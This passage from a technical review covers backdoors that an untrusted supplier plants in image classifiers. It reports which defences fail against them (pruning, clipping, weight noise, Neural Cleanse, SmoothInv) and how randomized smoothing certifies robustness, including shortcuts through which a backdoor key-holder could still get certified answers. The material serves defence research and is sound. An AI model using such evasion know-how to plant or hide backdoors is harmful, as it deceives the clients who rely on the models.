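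The same patterns often worked on clean models, succeeding 53% of the time on average, compared with 93% on the backdoored models. In five of the 16 cases, they fooled the clean model at least 80% of the time. The comparison also favours the backdoor, because Eggen and colleagues computed each pattern for the backdoored model and then tried it on the clean one. An attacker who computed a pattern for the clean model might do better. Eggen and colleagues conclude that such patterns exist for all trained networks and an attacker need only find them. If so, the supplier is largely selling a natural weakness that it has made more reliable.

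The secret direction is also less well hidden than in the 2022 constructions. It comes from the way the network separates two classes, and Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong inspector can estimate it and knows how much the supplier amplified it. The 2022 proof does not apply here because it needs a random direction hidden in normally distributed weights. They conjecture that no practical test can tell whether somebody amplified the direction, because training also leaves strong directions in the weights. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has. They also do not know how strong the amplification can be before it becomes detectable.

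Ordinary accuracy tests may reveal some of these backdoors. Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, and for the Vision Transformer it never exceeded 3 percentage points. The convolutional network lost up to 9 points, falling from 93% to 84% on tissue images. On everyday photographs, it fell from 94% to 89% in one case. The standard test set for these photographs has 10,000 pictures, so the sampling error is about 0.3 points, and a buyer who knew what accuracy honest training achieves would notice a 5-point shortfall. The buyer may be able to look up published results for a standard architecture, even if they cannot train a clean model for comparison, as Eggen and colleagues assume.

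### Defences tried against the learned-direction backdoor

Eggen and colleagues tried three ways of altering the weights: removing some (pruning), limiting their size (clipping), and adding Gaussian noise. They limited each to changes that lowered accuracy by about 5%. The table gives the share of pictures that the pattern made the classifier assign to the attacker's class, across the 16 cases.

| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest |
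|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 53% | 96% |
| Backdoored, no defence | 85% | 93% | 100% |
| Backdoored, after pruning | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Backdoored, after clipping | 35% | 82% | 100% |
| Backdoored, after noise in the weights | 55% | 83% | 100% |

They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. The averages support this, but some of the individual results don't. In two cases, clipping removed most of the attack success that the backdoor had added. In one, on blood cells, it cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% on the clean model, and lowered accuracy by only one point. In the other, on tissue, it cut the rate from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% on the clean model, and lowered accuracy by three points. Pruning made the attack more reliable in some cases.

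Eggen and colleagues also trained the models for five more passes through the data, with and without pruning them first. The attack's success rate stayed high. They note that enough further training would remove any backdoor, because it amounts to training the model again. They interpret the result as a sign that the 2022 theorem about surviving gradient descent extends roughly to their models, although that theorem concerns networks rewritten so that every gradient is zero, and theirs are not. They measured the backdoor's survival over five passes but did not prove it.

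Neural Cleanse, the detector that searches for a patch sending images to one class, failed in all 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues counted a case as a success if the detector identified the attacker's class in at least half of the ten repetitions. A second detector, SmoothInv, tries to reconstruct the hidden pattern from noisy versions of a single picture. It found patterns that worked for the attacker's class, but often found equally good ones for other classes, so it did not reliably identify the attacker's class.

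Theorem 7.1 covers a defence that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of each incoming picture. Eggen and colleagues did not try this defence. SmoothInv uses noisy pictures to search for a trigger, and the noise in the table was added to the weights.

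## Experiments with noise as a defence

Most measurements of smoothing come from research on natural adversarial examples, in which researchers trained the models themselves, without backdoors. A client can still use them to judge the defence's drawbacks, because its guarantee holds for any model, with or without a backdoor. Models differ in how well they classify noisy copies of an input. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r. This is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the votes show that no change of Euclidean length up to r alters the label.

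### Certified accuracy on photographs

In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their smoothed classifiers labelled up to 67% of the test photographs correctly. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) lists their certified accuracy as 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0.

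These radii are small. An ImageNet picture is usually given to a classifier as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by a third of the step between neighbouring shades, of which there are 256, moves the picture by 0.5. Turning a single black pixel white moves it by √3, or about 1.7, so a certificate at radius 1.0 does not cover that change. But a signature of 10,000 bits, written into the lowest bits of 10,000 colour values, moves the picture by at most 0.39, so a certificate at radius 0.5 covers a backdoor of that kind.

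Certified accuracy at these radii has since risen by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points. Lei and colleagues trained a network to represent a picture and its noisy versions similarly, so that it classifies a noisy copy in one step. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) removed noise from each copy before classifying it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) chose the noise scale separately for each picture.

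| Work | Noisy copies | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter | 100,000 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 10,000 | 77% | 63% | 45% | 27% |
| Lei and colleagues, larger model | 100,000 | 77% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 74% | 61% | 48% | 17% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% |

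The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, whereas Lei and colleagues tested 500. With 100 photographs, sampling error alone could shift a figure of 64% by about nine points either way. Comparisons between papers are also rough. All three 2025 papers report results for the same earlier method, which puts a ready-made denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier. Their figures for it at radius 1.0 differ (41%, 52% and 54%), at least partly because they used different classifiers.

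Most rows also make the defence look better than it is, because they combine classifiers that use different noise scales, whereas a client has to pick one. In Sun and colleagues' results, the ready-made denoiser and classifier certified 74% at radius 0, 52% at 1.0 and nothing at 2.0 with σ = 0.5. With σ = 1.0, they certified 56%, 37% and 24%. Nothing was certified at 2.0 with σ = 0.5 because, with 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6. Choosing σ = 1.0 to cover changes of length 2.0 therefore lowers the certified share by 18 percentage points at radius 0 and 15 at radius 1.0.

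Choosing the noise scale for each input is meant to soften this trade-off. An attacker who could change the noise scale with a small alteration to the input might change the answer too, so Sun and colleagues also smooth the model that picks the scale. They certify a radius within which the chosen scale stays constant, and use the smaller of that radius and the classifier's own. The gain on ImageNet was modest. Their method did slightly worse than the ready-made pair with σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5, but it still certified 17% at radius 2.0, where that pair certified nothing.

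Certification remains slow. On one graphics card, Lei and colleagues' larger model took 101 seconds per photograph with 100,000 noisy copies, and their smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), certifying one small picture took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

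### What a client can do with a finished model

Nearly all the good results depend on preparing the classifier for noise, which a client who receives a finished model has not done. Lin and colleagues report that, with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing of an ImageNet classifier trained without noise labelled only 0.4% of photographs correctly and certified none at radius 1.0. When the classifier was trained with noise, the figures were 56.5% and 34.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the classifier trained without noise scored 8.4%, no better than guessing.

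Theorem 7.1 still holds for such a classifier, but the stable answers it guarantees are nearly all wrong. A client who doesn't want to reveal σ to the supplier can put a denoiser in front of the model.

The best denoisers come from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. The client adds noise σ·ε to a picture x, and the denoiser estimates ε and subtracts its estimate ε̂. The classifier then receives

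x + σ·(ε − ε̂).

With a perfect estimate, the classifier would receive the original picture, but in practice some error remains, and it grows with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this error can push pictures outside the range the classifier learned to handle. They therefore searched for the noise that most confused the classifier after denoising, and trained the classifier further on the resulting pictures.

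In their comparison, adding a denoiser to a ready-made classifier, which doesn't require access to the model's weights, certified 62% of photographs at radius 0.5 and 54% at 1.0. Further training, which does require the weights, raised this to 68% and 59% with ordinary denoised pictures, and to 74% and 64% with the confusing ones. A client who only rents the model can therefore get most of the benefit, provided that a good denoiser exists for its data. One can download a denoiser with 552 million parameters for photographs, but the bank would probably have to train its own for loan applications. The denoiser can come from an untrusted source, because the guarantee covers it and the classifier together.

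### Shortcuts and the untrusted supplier

Some faster methods keep the guarantee. One, by Václav Voráček, stops drawing noisy copies as soon as the votes are clear enough. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it cut the time per ImageNet photograph from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds and certified almost the same share of photographs at every radius. It still queries the model on noisy copies, so a malicious supplier gains nothing from it.

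Other shortcuts don't run the classifier on noisy copies of the input, which matters a great deal when the model may contain a backdoor. Lin and colleagues' method evaluates the classifier once, on the original input, and uses the network's derivatives to estimate how noise would affect the scores. They report 67.0% accuracy at radius 0 and 46.5% at radius 1.0, in 10.8 seconds and without noise in training. But ordinary smoothing, which does run the classifier on noisy copies, got only 0.4% right for a model trained without noise, so the 67% can hardly describe how such a model behaves under noise.

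The problem is worse for a backdoored model. Derivatives describe a function only very close to one point, and a supplier can easily build a model that is flat there and jumps a little further away. The method also takes its answer from the model's scores on the unblurred input. If that input carries a valid signature, the key-holder chose those scores, so the method could return and certify the key-holder's answer.

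*RRISE* describes a different shortcut, which trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the original input in a single step. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and after about 100,000 queries the method had saved as much computation as its training used. A calibration step keeps the predicted radius below the true one with a chosen probability, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration examples, which excludes inputs altered with a backdoor key. In the experiments, the surrogate started as a copy of the classifier and only its final part was retrained, so it could contain a backdoor that a supplier had put in the classifier.

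A client can also lose the guarantee by discarding some of the noisy copies before the vote, such as those the model classifies with low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine copies out of ten. If the model labels 90% of the remaining copies "yes" and 10% "no", putting those shares into the 2019 formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But these "yes" and "no" copies are only 9% and 1% of all the copies, and with those shares the formula gives 0.49σ.

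The larger figure can be wrong because a small change to the input also changes which copies survive. In a one-dimensional example, Khilji and colleagues calculated a supposed radius of 0.19 for an input whose label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the supposed radii of a published confidence filter. Without further information about the filter, the surviving votes alone cannot guarantee any radius. A dishonest supplier could exploit this, because it decides where the model reports low confidence. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem without extra computation. Discarding copies is harmless if the region of inputs that the client keeps is convex, as when the client keeps only copies whose values all lie between fixed limits.

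### Inputs with many coordinates

A Euclidean radius is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who changes every coordinate slightly. An attacker who may change each of d coordinates by up to η can make a change of length η√d. For an ImageNet picture, changing every colour value by eight shades, a common standard in attack research, gives a length of 12.2. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, where σ is the noise scale. Covering this change therefore requires a noise scale of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

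A different kind of noise does not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, studied noise of any shape that protects every possible classifier against changes of up to η per coordinate. They proved that in at least 99% of the coordinates, the variance of the noise must be at least of order

η²·d·(1 − δ)/δ²,

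where δ is the lead in vote share that the top label needs for the guarantee to apply. The noise in each coordinate therefore has to grow in proportion to √d.

The proof requires the guarantee to hold for all classifiers, so every allowed shift must leave the distribution of the noise almost unchanged. Otherwise, some classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original and break the guarantee. At least d/2 of these shifts are perpendicular to one another and have length of order η√d, because they point towards the corners of a cube. The noise must be wide enough in each of these directions to hide the shift, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of these widths add up.

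*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) also proved that, for a large class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change per coordinate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in its family, and uniform noise in a cube does worse. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to any smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise.

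Adding noise is a more practical defence for small pictures. On CIFAR-10, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of the test pictures against changes of two shades in every value, with 78.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. That was the best certified result in their comparison, but they considered it too low for security-critical uses. The number of coordinates matters even less for a loan form with 25 numerical fields, where √d is only 5.

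The limit for Euclidean changes doesn't shrink as the dimension d grows if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the Euclidean radius shrinks with d, because the bound it quotes contains the factor 5/√d. But the bound multiplies this factor by a typical length of the noise, which grows like σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ. The bound shrinks only if the noise's length grows more slowly than √d. The length has to grow more slowly when a classifier can't tolerate the same noise in ever more coordinates.

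One of two responses to these limits is to add less noise where it does the most harm. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) first use a noisy copy of the picture to decide which parts to mask, and their proof covers both steps together. Against changes measured by their largest coordinate, this method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by at most 1.6 percentage points.

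The other approach is to learn more about the particular classifier. The usual certificate assumes the least robust classifier that would produce the observed votes, so the actual one may be much more robust. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) proved that for some sharply curved decision boundaries, the gap between certified and actual robustness becomes as large as possible as d grows. They also tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers by slightly widening the noise. The share of votes for the label rose on nearly half of the correctly classified pictures, which suggests that the usual certificate was too cautious for those pictures.

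Their remedy is to query the classifier with several kinds of noise. The extra queries are used only to compute the certificate, so they do not lower accuracy. They also suit a client with an untrusted supplier, because the certificate still covers the worst case consistent with the client's measurements. However, the number of noise distributions required by the general proof grows exponentially with d. Prior knowledge about the classifier would reduce this number, but the client can't trust such knowledge if it comes from the supplier.

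*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) shows that with two kinds of noise, the certified Euclidean radius grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, if the classifier is right on nearly all noisy copies within a certain distance of the input. With a realistic number of samples, sampling error soon stops this growth, though the radius is still larger than with standard randomized smoothing.

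### Smoothing against poisoned data

Researchers have also used smoothing against backdoors that enter through the training data. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Wang and colleagues treated training and prediction as a single calculation that takes in the training set and the picture to classify. They added noise to both inputs and took a vote among the resulting answers. They found that smoothing can in principle certify robustness against backdoors, but that existing methods had limited effect.

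*RAB*, by Weber and colleagues (2020), also smooths the training process. The defender makes many noisy copies of the training set, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote among their predictions. If the winning label has a large enough lead, a limited change to the training pictures could not have altered the result.

The limit applies to all the changes combined, which helps explain the weak results. If an attacker adds a trigger of length t to m training pictures, the training set as a whole moves by t√m. With a noise scale of 1 and 99% of the votes, the 2019 formula covers a total change of 2.3. A faint trigger of length 0.1 in 500 pictures is within that limit, since it moves the set by 2.2. But turning a 3 × 3 patch of black pixels white is a change of length 5.2, and doing so in 500 pictures moves the set by 116. The attacker may also have changed labels, which the defender has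 to allow for separately.

Each vote also requires a full training run. Even if all the runs give the same answer, the defender needs about 690 of them to show, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, that at least 99% of all possible runs would agree. The defender can reuse the trained classifiers for later pictures.

These methods defend against a weaker attacker than the one in the 2022 paper. Wang's and Weber's attackers corrupt part of the data, while the defender runs the training and adds the noise. A bank could use such a method if it trains its own model on outside data, but not if it buys a finished model, because the supplier runs the training and could skip the noise or add a backdoor afterwards. The defence in Theorem 7.1 doesn't require the supplier's cooperation, since the bank adds the noise itself when an application arrives.

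Noise at that stage can also stop a trigger learned from poisoned data if the trigger is short enough. The best methods of 2025 certified 64% to 74% of ImageNet photographs at a radius that covers a faint pattern of length 0.4. The white patch of nine pixels has a length of 5.2, well beyond the largest radius in the table.
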